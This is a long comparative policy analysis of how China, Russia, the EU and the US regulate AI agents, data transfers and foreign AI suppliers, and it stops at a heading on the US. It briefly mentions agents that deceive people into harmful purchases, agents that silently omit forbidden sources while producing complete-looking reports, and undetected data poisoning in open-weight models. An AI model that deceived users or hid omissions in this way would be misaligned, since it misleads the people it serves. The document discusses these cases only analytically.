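The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm O'Melveny, infers the order's legal basis from the office that issued it, which reviews foreign investment for threats to national security. Under 2021 measures, that office can review a deal even if nobody has reported it, impose conditions on it or prohibit it. Other legal routes were less useful because export control and data transfer rules give regulators no power to reverse a sale, and a competition case would have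 required evidence and a published explanation. China had never before used the 2021 measures to undo a completed deal.

Chinese officials can enforce the law only at home, so Manus, a Singaporean company, and Meta, its Californian buyer, are both beyond their reach. O'Melveny points out that the order refers to the Manus "project" and names no legal entity, as if to disregard where the company is registered. The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block* attributes to the NDRC an argument that Manus's founders, technology or data still tied it to China. The NDRC has published no argument, so this is a plausible guess. Beijing more clearly had practical leverage, because Manus had Chinese founders, Chinese shareholders and remaining assets in China, and Meta earns a lot from Chinese companies that advertise to customers abroad. In March a foreign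 ministry spokesperson denied knowing anything about rumours that China had barred Manus executives from leaving the country.

Meta complied. The Next Web, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported a deadline of several weeks and a demand to restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June Meta had separated Manus from its data and told staff to phase it out. The founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. Also in June, the Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. Earlier investors eventually paid for the buyback. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) names Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan among them and puts the price at $2 billion.

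The separation also affected users. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reports that Manus scheduled some users' data from the period of Meta's ownership for deletion on 23 and 24 August. Those users had to back up their files and could not use their accounts for about two days. On 1 September Manus resumed business as an independent company under its founders.

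Commentators disagree about whether the order kept any valuable technology in China. 宋 argues that Manus built its agent from other companies' models and open-source software, and that competitors could copy its framework fairly easily. Zhan Kai, a lawyer cited by Caixin, says Manus has its own technology for planning, memory and tool calls. If 宋 is right, the order did more to warn other founders than to protect secrets. O'Melveny expects it to discourage foreign purchases of AI companies with Chinese origins, wherever they are registered. The order determined who could own Manus, but it did not restrict what the agent does for a user in Brazil or Germany.

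### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to their export control list, 23 of them in AI. The ministries would ban some exports and require a licence for others. The state-run newspaper Global Times reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. It would also cover agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government work, a description that does not fit ordinary shopping or office agents.

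The most important distinction in the draft is between exporting technology and providing access to it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology overseas, but not when foreign customers use a model through a website, an app, a software subscription or a programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another. This distinction makes sense for a government that wants to keep control, because a model that foreigners use over the internet can stay on a server in China, where officials can inspect it and the provider can withdraw it. Beijing has much less control over a copy that a company has installed abroad.

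If the German manufacturer used a Chinese model through a programming interface, no Chinese licence would be needed, but its files might travel to China. If it asked the Chinese provider to install the model in Germany to keep the files there, the provider might need a licence. The controls would therefore apply to the arrangement that other countries' data localization laws encourage. The ministries have softened the controls by offering simplified licensing to Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad.

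Simplified licensing would also apply to exports of open-source technology, and anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. The exemption covers existing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's help. Banning their export would achieve little because copies are already all over the world.

The ministry says the controls are partly meant to stop misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) repeats the official position that the revision is routine and aimed at no particular country. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne presents the revision as part of China's competition with the United States. Reuters had also reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access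 to China's most advanced models. Those limits would go further than the October draft, which does not restrict such access.

The controls themselves are only a proposal, which the public could comment on until 15 November. But one part already applies. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register certain technology transfers while they wait for the final rules.

### Security and self-determination against censorship and state access

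The security argument for China's doctrine has become stronger as countries have come to depend on AI. American controls on advanced chips have helped hold back Chinese developers, so Beijing has good reason to fear depending on foreign agents as well. The argument from self-determination is that no country should have to accept rules written by a more powerful one. That argument appeals well beyond China, and the African Union uses similar reasoning when it refuses to tolerate even minor intrusions into its members' networks.

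Critics reply that this self-determination belongs to the government rather than to internet users. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American research institute, identifies control of information as a central goal of China's early AI rules. Its later study (2024) traced the first two sets of rules, on recommendation algorithms and synthetic content, to the Communist Party's long-standing concern about online content. It also found that academics, journalists and company researchers had helped to shape the rules, so censorship is not the whole explanation. The 2026 Opinions continue the pattern by requiring agents to respect "mainstream societal values" and encouraging platforms to develop agents for "public opinion guidance". Censorship may be harder to notice in an agent than in a chatbot, because a chatbot visibly refuses, while an agent can skip a forbidden source and still produce a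 report that looks complete.

The other main criticism is of compelled access, a government's legal power to make a provider hand over data. The Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies want data for an investigation, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires them to assist intelligence work. Officials within the state's security apparatus approve the requests and don't need a warrant from an independent court. Data localization makes these powers more effective by keeping the data, and the staff who can unlock it, inside the country. Agents make compelled access more intrusive because their logs may record everything a person asked for, read and bought.

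The Manus order is also hard to reconcile with Xi's principle that states should not interfere in each other's affairs, because it undid the sale of a company that had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Singapore's government did not treat the order as interference. According to Caixin, the government found no breach of local law and said it respected other countries' security concerns. But if Chinese origins are enough to keep a company under Beijing's authority after it has moved its headquarters and core employees abroad, it is unclear how a founder could end that authority, and the United States could make the same claim over every company abroad that began in California.

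## What does Russia claim, and how does it treat foreign AI?

Russia claims authority over information itself and the networks that carry it. It enforces the claim with filtering equipment inside operators' networks and a law on where companies first record citizens' data. A July 2026 law on large AI models lets the government reserve particular uses for Russian models but does not ban foreign ones. Developers have built most of the Russian models on a Chinese model.

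### Information sovereignty

President Putin approved Russia's current Information Security Doctrine in December 2016. Western governments usually talk about cybersecurity, meaning the protection of computers and networks. The doctrine's "information security" also includes protecting people, society and the state from harmful information, so a foreign news article can count as a threat, much as a computer virus does. The doctrine warns that foreign influence is eroding traditional Russian values, especially among the young. Its goals include protecting Russian sovereignty in "information space" and developing a national system to manage the Russian part of the internet. It also notes that Russian industry depends heavily on foreign information technology.

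Russia's doctrine of cyber sovereignty starts from foreign threats, whereas Xi Jinping's starts from every state's equal right to govern its own internet. The Russian doctrine gives the state a reason to check an AI model's answers, because they are information too, and to distrust any foreign supplier. That distrust has some basis. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft.

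### The sovereign internet law

Federal Law 90-FZ, usually called the "sovereign internet" law, took effect in November 2019. Its sponsors presented it as a defence against foreign attempts to disconnect Russia from the internet, and cited the American cyber strategy of 2018. The law lets the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, take over the routing of internet traffic when it finds a threat to the network. The law also created a national version of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, so that Russian sites could keep working if the country were cut off.

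The filtering equipment has had the most effect so far. Before 2019, Roskomnadzor sent operators a list of banned addresses and each operator did its own blocking. In 2018, the regulator tried to block the messaging service Telegram by banning millions of addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, which broke unrelated services while Telegram mostly kept working. Operators must now install equipment that Roskomnadzor supplies and controls remotely. The equipment inspects traffic, recognises which service it belongs to, and drops it or slows it down. When Roskomnadzor used this method to slow Twitter in March 2021, it accidentally slowed other sites whose names contained "t.co", Twitter's short address, including microsoft.com.

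Encryption hides what an agent sends to its model but usually leaves the server's name visible. Roskomnadzor can therefore block a foreign model provider for everyone in Russia, but it can't pick out one agent or one harmful command, so network blocking is less precise than an order to the provider. The equipment also has no effect on traffic that never enters Russia, such as the names and phone numbers of Russian citizens that went from Germany to Ireland in the valve example.

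### Where companies must first record personal data

Russia tries to control cross-border traffic through its data laws. Law 242-FZ, in force since September 2015, required companies that collect Russian citizens' personal data to record and store it in databases in Russia. Roskomnadzor blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not complying, and a 2019 law added fines of up to 18 million roubles for repeated breaches.

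An amendment in force since 1 July 2025 turned this duty into a prohibition. With a few exceptions, nobody collecting citizens' data may record or store it in a foreign database. The old wording arguably let a company write to a Russian and a foreign database at the same time, and the new wording does not. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) applies the rule only to the initial collection, after which a company may send the data abroad if it notifies Roskomnadzor. SHINE's *Russia to ban overseas storage of personal data starting July 1* overstates the change by describing it as an end to foreign databases at every stage of processing. The narrower reading fits the rest of the law better, because parliament would have had no reason to rewrite the rules on transfers abroad in July 2026 if it had already banned the transfers.

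The July 2026 changes gave Roskomnadzor, the regulator, more discretion. Russia used to presume that every party to the Council of Europe's data protection convention protected personal data adequately. AEB's *Cross-border transfer of personal data in Russia* (2026) reports that Roskomnadzor alone now decides which countries provide adequate protection. Ireland, for example, is a party to the convention but no longer qualifies automatically.

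Suppose a clinic in Kazan uses an agent whose model runs in Ireland. If patients type their details straight into the agent and a foreign server records them first, the clinic has probably broken the localization rule. The clinic complies if it first records the details in a Russian database and the agent reads them from there. But sending the details to the model may still count as a transfer abroad, which the clinic has to report to Roskomnadzor in advance. Before reporting it, the clinic must collect certain information from the foreign authorities or recipients, according to Pepeliaev Group's *Restrictions and measures of state support for business* (2025). It can do that for a model provider it has chosen, but not for a translation tool that the model picks during a task. Thotahewage and Tarasenko advise companies not to upload personal data to AI systems at all, which would rule out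 much of what a clinic might want an agent to do.

Whether Russia's personal data law covers the German manufacturer depends on who the Russians on its contact list are. Since 2022 the law has expressly covered foreign companies that process Russian citizens' data under a contract with those citizens or with their consent. The manufacturer has such a contract with its own employees, but it may have neither a contract with a delivery firm's employees nor their consent. Even where the law applies, Roskomnadzor cannot inspect computers in Germany or Ireland. It could fine the manufacturer or block its website in Russia, but neither would matter much to a company with no Russian assets or customers.

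### The restriction on cross-border AI that disappeared

The first draft of Russia's AI law, which the Ministry of Digital Development published on 18 March 2026, would have covered the manufacturer's agent much more directly. The draft defined cross-border AI as technology whose creation, use, transfer or destruction involves the people or territory of two or more states, according to KKMP's *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), a law firm's summary. Nearly every agent that uses the internet would meet this definition, as would most chatbots. On KKMP's account, the draft allowed Russian legislation to ban or restrict such technology but did not itself ban it, though some lawyers later called the clause a ban.

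The draft would also have required anyone who used AI alone to make a decision affecting a citizen's rights to tell that citizen, who could have appealed if a state body had made the decision. Operators would have had to suspend a system immediately if it threatened life, health or national security. State information systems could have used only "trusted" models that met the security agencies' requirements and processed data only in Russia.

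In May the ministry was still adding restrictions. www1.ru (2026) reported that a revised draft would have let the government require domestic models in banking, with the central bank's agreement. By 22 June the authorities had dropped the idea of banning foreign models, according to CNews' *Российские власти передумали запрещать иностранные нейросети* (2026). The final text has no clauses on cross-border AI or trusted models, and no detailed rules on liability.

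Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) links the cuts to the draft to criticism from a presidential council on civil law, which found that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. That would explain the removal of the copyright clauses, but hardly that of the cross-border clause, which was more likely dropped because Russian companies use foreign models. The restriction could return in later subordinate acts, where the drafters had left the matter of cross-border models, as www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported.

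The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill on 8 July. It became Federal Law 243-FZ on 26 July.

### Sovereign and national models

The law covers only "large foundation models". According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), these are programs that learn from data and perform intellectual tasks at a human level or better. They must also serve as a basis for other software, handle many different tasks and have at least 1 billion parameters, or weights. This threshold is low, since Denuo notes that businesses already use models with 3 billion or more. Thotahewage and Tarasenko count ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek among the models covered, along with Russia's YandexGPT and GigaChat. The law does not cover a program that only recommends products. It has no separate category for agents, so it applies to them through the models they use.

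Two kinds of Russian model can receive a special status, which brings state support and access to reserved uses.

| Condition | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A Russian-controlled company | A Russian-controlled company |
| Components | All the developer's own | May include foreign components, even whole models, under an open-source licence |
| Control of the model | The developer controls every stage and can reproduce the whole process, including training | The developer sets and can change the essential characteristics |
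| Data centers | In Russia and owned by a Russian company | In Russia and owned by a Russian company |
| Content | Complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | The same |

A company is Russian-controlled if the state, or a Russian citizen with no other nationality, holds more than half the votes. Denuo points out that this allows a foreign minority partner. Thotahewage and Tarasenko put the threshold at 50% or more of the capital, which would also allow an equal partnership, but Pepeliaev Group and Denuo agree on the stricter threshold.

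The content condition follows from the 2016 doctrine. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, quoted in Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), said the government wanted "to give Russian AI its own color". This kind of check suits a chatbot better than an agent, because an agent can express the approved values and still pay the wrong supplier. The law also requires developers of both kinds of model to take security measures, set operating rules and keep technical documentation, but it contains little about the decisions an agent makes by itself.

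The law takes effect in stages:

- **1 September 2026:** the general provisions came into force.
- **1 March 2027:** the rules on sovereign and national models take effect, along with the government's power to reserve uses for them.
- **1 September 2032:** a transition period ends. Until then, a reservation does not apply to systems whose models existed or were in use on 1 March 2027, as long as the data stays in Russia.

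The condition attached to the transition period favours open-weight models. A Russian company could keep running one on a server in Moscow until 2032, but it could not keep sending requests to a model in Ireland, because its data would leave the country. The authorities have not yet set specific penalties for breaking the law, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

### The list of reserved uses

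Companies may choose foreign models outside the reserved uses. The law's effect on foreign AI therefore depends mostly on a list that the government has not yet adopted.

Officials have given different accounts of what will be on the list. The explanatory note to the law mentions state information systems. In June, Grigorenko's office said that critical infrastructure would come first, but in August *В РФ определили первые отрасли для приоритетного внедрения суверенных ИИ-моделей* (Ведомости, 2026) named education and public services. In late November, *Российский ИИ по обязанности. Минцифры назвало четыре сферы, где хочет ужесточить правила* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, had named education, healthcare, public administration and critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure is a very broad category, since under Russian law it includes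 banking, energy, transport and communications.

Shadaev's ministry wants sovereign and national models to be mandatory in all four areas, with some exceptions. Some other participants in a government strategy session wanted to allow only sovereign models, while others wanted organisations to be free to install and retrain open foreign ones. Shadaev also proposed letting organisations that use a sovereign model run an open foreign model alongside it, which would show where the Russian one does worse. The comparison would be useful, but running both models would also weaken the requirement, because staff would presumably give important work to whichever did it better.

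The ministry published draft rules for awarding the two statuses on 27 November. Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) describes the procedure. An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would first test the model against Russian law and "cultural context". The developer would then apply to the ministry, which would seek the security agencies' agreement before a government commission decided. Successful models would go on a public register. The ministry plans to bring the main provisions into force on 1 March 2027, and Shadaev expects at least two sovereign models and several national ones that spring. Parliament may change the law itself before then. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, said in July that the Duma must return to the law's main provisions by the end of 2026, according to Государственная Дума's *Принят закон о развитии технологий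 искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026).

### Russian models with Chinese weights

Few Russian models could qualify as sovereign. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) cites the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, which tested five leading Russian models and concluded that four were built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from China's Alibaba. Yandex, Russia's largest search company, acknowledges in its documentation that it started from Qwen's weights, which it says made training about ten times faster than starting from random ones. The fifth model, GigaChat from the state-run bank Sber, failed some fairly basic tasks in the tests, and its developers said that a DeepSeek model had inspired it.

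The national category gives models like Yandex's a route to official status. Their dependence on China is mild in one respect, because Alibaba cannot withdraw weights that Yandex has already downloaded, and China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public. But a Russian developer cannot fully inspect what it has downloaded. Shadaev has said that open models, unlike open-source software, keep some components or details closed. Russia's draft rules would require the developer of a national model to control its essential characteristics and be free to retrain it, but neither requirement guarantees that the developer would detect data poisoning in the original model.

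Chips are a more serious problem because nobody can download them. The most capable Nvidia chips have been under embargo since 2022. bne IntelliNews, again citing Novaya Gazeta Europe, reports that unofficial imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Chinese manufacturers serve their domestic customers first, and Russia's own Baikal AI chips are not due until about 2029 or 2030. All Russian companies together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, while four American companies planned capital spending of at least $635 billion for 2026. Pepeliaev Group's list of conditions for sovereign status does not mention where chips come from, so a model trained on American processors could apparently qualify.

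Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the Russian software company InfoWatch, predicts that the law will entrench Sber and Yandex and cause the domestic AI industry to collapse. This is hard to assess because the government has not yet reserved any uses. She also complains that the law fails to protect citizens from autonomous decisions, which is easier to support because the March draft included such protections and the final law dropped them.

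The risk of a monopoly depends partly on which status the government requires. If it reserved hospitals and power grids for sovereign models, GigaChat might at first have little competition, despite its weak results. If it also allowed national models, hospitals could choose among several Russian products, but most of those products would probably use Alibaba's weights.

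## What does the European Union claim, and how far do its rules reach?

The European Union claims authority over data and AI to protect people's rights wherever their data goes and to make Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers of cloud computing and AI, most of them American. The laws protecting those rights also bind companies outside Europe. The EU's data protection law and parts of its AI law already apply. The Cloud and AI Development Act, the main law meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, is still a proposal.

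### Personal data sent abroad

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers organisations established in the EU and foreign ones that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It protects people regardless of citizenship, because the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right of the individual. The Russians on the German manufacturer's contact list have the same GDPR rights as the Germans on it, whereas Russia's localization rule protects only Russian citizens.

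The GDPR lets a company send personal data to any country as long as the data stays protected, so it is not a data localization law. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* names the two usual ways of ensuring this. An *adequacy decision* is a finding by the European Commission, the EU's executive, that another country offers "essentially equivalent" protection. Data can then go there as freely as to another EU country. *Standard contractual clauses* are Commission-written terms in which the foreign recipient promises to handle the data to European standards. The GDPR also allows narrow exceptions, such as explicit consent, and separately limits when a company may hand over data on a foreign court's order. European regulators usually leave the sender to judge whether a transfer is lawful and penalise the sender afterwards if it was wrong, whereas China's internet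 regulator examines the largest transfers in advance.

In the valve purchase, the contact list went from Germany to Ireland, which is not a transfer abroad under the GDPR. If the agent had also sent the list to the translation tool in Singapore, the manufacturer would normally have needed to sign standard contractual clauses with the tool's operator, because the Commission has made no adequacy decision for Singapore. When an agent picks a tool during a task, there is no time to sign them.

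### Three frameworks for transfers to the United States

The adequacy decisions that matter most for AI concern the United States, where most of the large cloud and model providers are based. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has annulled two of them: the decision on the Safe Harbor framework in 2015 and the decision on its successor, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains that American surveillance practices failed European standards for privacy and redress both times. The 2020 judgment, *Schrems II*, arose from a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, about Facebook's transfers of data from Ireland.

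The court found in *Schrems II* that American law let intelligence agencies collect more data about Europeans than was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge this in court. It upheld the standard clauses but required the sender to check whether the destination country's law allows the recipient to keep its promises, and to stop the transfer if extra safeguards such as encryption cannot solve the problem. This requirement was needed because a contract between two companies does not bind an intelligence agency. European judges have no authority over American surveillance, but the judgment gave the US government a commercial reason to change its rules.

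In October 2022 President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to limit surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and had a Data Protection Review Court set up to hear complaints from abroad. On 10 July 2023 the Commission adopted an adequacy decision for the resulting EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The decision covers only American companies that certify they follow the framework's principles.

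Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, notes that Latombe sits on the board of the French data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity. Latombe argued that American agencies still collected data in bulk without enough control, and that the Review Court was not independent of the government that created it. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It found that the rules protect the Review Court's judges from arbitrary dismissal and that judicial review after collection is enough. It assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, so its judgment does not settle whether later changes in Washington have weakened the safeguards.

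Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, asking the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's decision, according to the notice on EUR-Lex. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, calls the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington. That description is fair, because the safeguards rest on a presidential order, which a president can revoke without Congress. If the court annulled the framework, companies could still use standard clauses, but they would have to show that American surveillance did not undermine them. That would be hard for a German company whose agent sends staff records to a model in Virginia, because the model cannot process the records while they are encrypted.

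### When the AI Act covers an agent abroad

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not define "agent", but that agents meet every part of its definition of an AI system. When an agent is built on another company's model, the Act places one set of duties on the model provider and another on the companies that supply and use the agent.

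The Act covers three groups of companies:

- providers anywhere in the world that put an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or put a system into service there
- deployers established or located in the EU
- providers and deployers outside the EU, if people use the system's output inside it

Without the rule on output, a German employer could avoid the Act by having a firm in India run an agent that ranks job applicants and send back only the ranking. The Act's preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, so output that arrives there by accident is probably not covered.

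In the valve purchase, the Act covers the American model provider, because it sells its model in Europe, and the German manufacturer, because it is a deployer there. It does not cover the Chinese supplier, which only received an order from someone else's agent. A harder case is an agent that books a hotel in Rome for a traveller in Brazil. The Act counts decisions as output, and the hotel acts on the booking in Italy, so the Act may cover the agent's provider even if it has never sold anything in Europe. On this reading, the Act would cover almost any agent that can buy from a European website, but the practical burden would be small because the Act places few duties on ordinary booking agents. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office, which helps the Commission enforce the Act, had issued no guidance on agents.

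Enforcement abroad remains difficult. Several European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no EU office, but the company disputes their jurisdiction. Foreign providers of general-purpose models must normally appoint a representative in the EU, so regulators at least have someone to contact. Authorities can also order a system off the EU market, which is a serious threat to a provider with many European customers but not to one with none.

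### Duties in force and duties postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for many high-risk systems were due to apply. The dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator, give this timetable:

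| Duty | Applies from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | An agent that deceives people into harmful purchases |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | The model inside the purchasing agent |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | A customer service agent |
| Bans on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | An image generator |
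| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | An agent that screens job applicants |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 | AI in a medical device |

The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the amendments for a general pause. They do, however, substantially delay duties for the most consequential agents, including managing risks, keeping logs and providing for human oversight. These duties apply in high-risk fields such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that buys valves is in none of these fields, but the same model would fall under the high-risk rules if a company used it to rank job applicants, because the rules depend on how an agent is used rather than how it is built.

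### Agents whose behaviour drifts

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements. Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour during use, for example because it has accumulated memories or adjusted to feedback. A recruitment agent might gradually favour applicants who resemble those managers chose before, even though nobody has released a new version of it.

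The Act allows changes that the provider foresaw and assessed before putting the system on the market. An unforeseen change that affects compliance is a "substantial modification", and a high-risk system then needs a new assessment. If nobody can trace how an agent's behaviour has changed, the provider cannot tell whether the agent needs a new assessment or show that the old one still holds.

The conclusion does not rule out all adaptive agents, because a provider could limit what the agent remembers, record each change and test the agent regularly. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, before the postponement, which gives providers of stand-alone systems until December 2027 to solve the problem. Nannini and colleagues recommend starting with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is feasible for an agent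 with five approved tools, but if the agent searches an open catalogue, the provider would probably have to restrict the catalogue first.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act stops a foreign supplier from withdrawing its service. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, is meant to reduce that risk. The Commission calculates that European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, and that three foreign companies control over 70%. It also concedes that enforcing data protection law produced better paperwork more than real change, and that data localization solved only part of the problem.

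Under the proposal, the Commission wants to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years and support a European platform for running large numbers of AI agents. The proposal would also rank cloud services by their independence from foreign control, which is the part that affects foreign providers most directly. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the conditions for the four "Union assurance levels", and a service at each level must also meet the conditions of the levels below it.

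| Level | Main conditions | Can a foreign-controlled provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider is established in the EU and keeps its infrastructure and customers' data there. It assesses itself. | Yes |
| 2 | Staff are also in the EU. Customers' data does not train foreign AI systems. An independent auditor checks compliance. | Yes, if it can prevent foreign access to data and foreign disruption of the service |
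| 3 | Staff are EU citizens. | Only if the Commission has recognised its home country |
| 4 | No foreign state or company controls the design or maintenance of the software. The service has a high-level cybersecurity certificate. | No |

Level 1 would be data localization in the strict sense, although a public body could explicitly ask for its data to go elsewhere. Even this level would probably exclude Chinese-controlled providers, because a foreign-controlled provider would have to guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. The text names no country, but China has had such a rule since 2021.

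All public bodies would have to use services at level 1 or above. Within a year of the Act entering into force, governments would also have to identify which public activities matter for "public order", in sectors such as energy and health and areas such as defence, policing and justice. Bodies carrying out these activities could buy only services at level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the government's assessment. The Commission could overrule that assessment. If an assessment required a body to change provider, it would have up to 12 months to do so. A public body could depart from the rules if no adequate service existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate.

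Private companies would be free to choose their providers, so the German manufacturer could keep its American one. But the Commission could later require private companies in critical sectors such as banking and energy to assess risks and take protective measures.

### Where American providers would fall

American companies could qualify for level 1 through an EU subsidiary with local servers. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* suggests that those that already have separate European operations may reach level 2 and possibly level 3. To reach level 2, a provider must show that its American parent cannot read customers' data, cut off the service or make it apply American sanctions that have no basis in European law. This is harder to show for a service that runs an AI model than for one that only stores encrypted files.

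For level 3, the Commission would have to recognise the United States as a whole. A recognised country must have an adequacy decision. It must not have measures that compel providers to disrupt services or hold back advanced technology, or measures that give it control over a provider in conflict with European rules on access to data. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that the American law on compelled access makes the stricter requirements "difficult to reach". American sanctions and export controls are further obstacles. The two European aims are also linked, because recognition requires an adequacy decision and a victory for Latombe would remove the only one the United States has.

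William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* describes a joint venture with a European partner as the realistic route for an American provider, citing S3NS, a subsidiary of the French company Thales that works with Google. The European partner would need to control the venture. Level 4 would be closed to American-controlled providers, but the Commission estimates that only about 1% of public services need it, so American companies have more to lose from how often governments choose level 3.

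The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must both agree to the Act. In December 2025 the Council asked for common criteria for sovereign cloud services. In November 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the proposal as legislation in progress. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of Parliament wanted it to strengthen European control over essential technologies. Jones Day says the target for adoption is late 2027. Since the Act would start to apply a year after entering into force, some public bodies might not have to change providers until late 2029.

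### Would it remove the "kill switch"?

Supporters of the Act fear that someone outside Europe holds a "kill switch" over its public services. The proposal warns that unilateral decisions abroad could interrupt these services, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for technologies that keep hospitals and power grids running. The danger is real, and the EU's own sanctions have led to such an interruption, when Microsoft suspended services to the sanctioned refiner Nayara Energy. The Mondaq version of William Fry's article adds that a leading American AI model was abruptly suspended nine days after the Commission presented its proposal.

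The ownership rules would leave much of Europe's dependence on American technology in place. The annexes exclude hardware, so a level 4 service could run entirely on American chips. The proposal also excludes AI models and covers only the service that delivers them. The exclusion of models is the more serious gap. A chip normally keeps working after its maker stops selling to Europe, so an embargo would hold back new data centers more than it would interrupt existing services. But an American company can immediately cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, so a European cloud service would need a copy that the developer cannot disable. The Commission has proposed a separate law on semiconductors, and the Cloud and AI Development Act would support European AI models, but neither would produce substitutes quickly.

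Other critics call the proposal protectionist. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include large American technology companies, attacked it on the day it appeared, and *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) sets out the group's position. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the critics are mostly from outside the EU and that several European organisations support the plan. The Commission replies that world trade rules on public procurement allow restrictions necessary to protect public order, and that most public services would not need the highest levels.

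That defence is convincing for the conditions on foreign access and disruption, which follow directly from the risk. It is weaker for the two conditions on trade. To be recognised for level 3, a country must keep its market open to European cloud companies and give them equal access to its public contracts, neither of which makes a hospital's data safer. The Commission also lists a larger market share for European providers by 2035 among the Act's objectives, so the proposal is partly industrial policy.

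Cattan (2026), in *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*, objects for nearly the opposite reason. Cattan thinks the Commission adopted the large technology companies' "AI first" vision when it made faster data center construction part of its strategy, against the wishes of many Europeans. A Parliament report on the Act has pushed back against that approach. If the Parliament slowed construction but kept the ownership rules, public bodies would have fewer European services to choose from, so more of those bodies could use the exception for cases where no adequate service exists.

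## What does the United States claim, and how do the four positions compare?

The United States argues abroad that data should move freely between countries, but it restricts what data American companies may send to China, Russia and four other countries. It rarely calls its position cyber sovereignty. Its power over foreign AI agents comes mostly from having the largest cloud and model providers based in the country. The US government can order these companies to stop serving a customer abroad or to hand over that customer's data.

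### The campaign against data sovereignty laws

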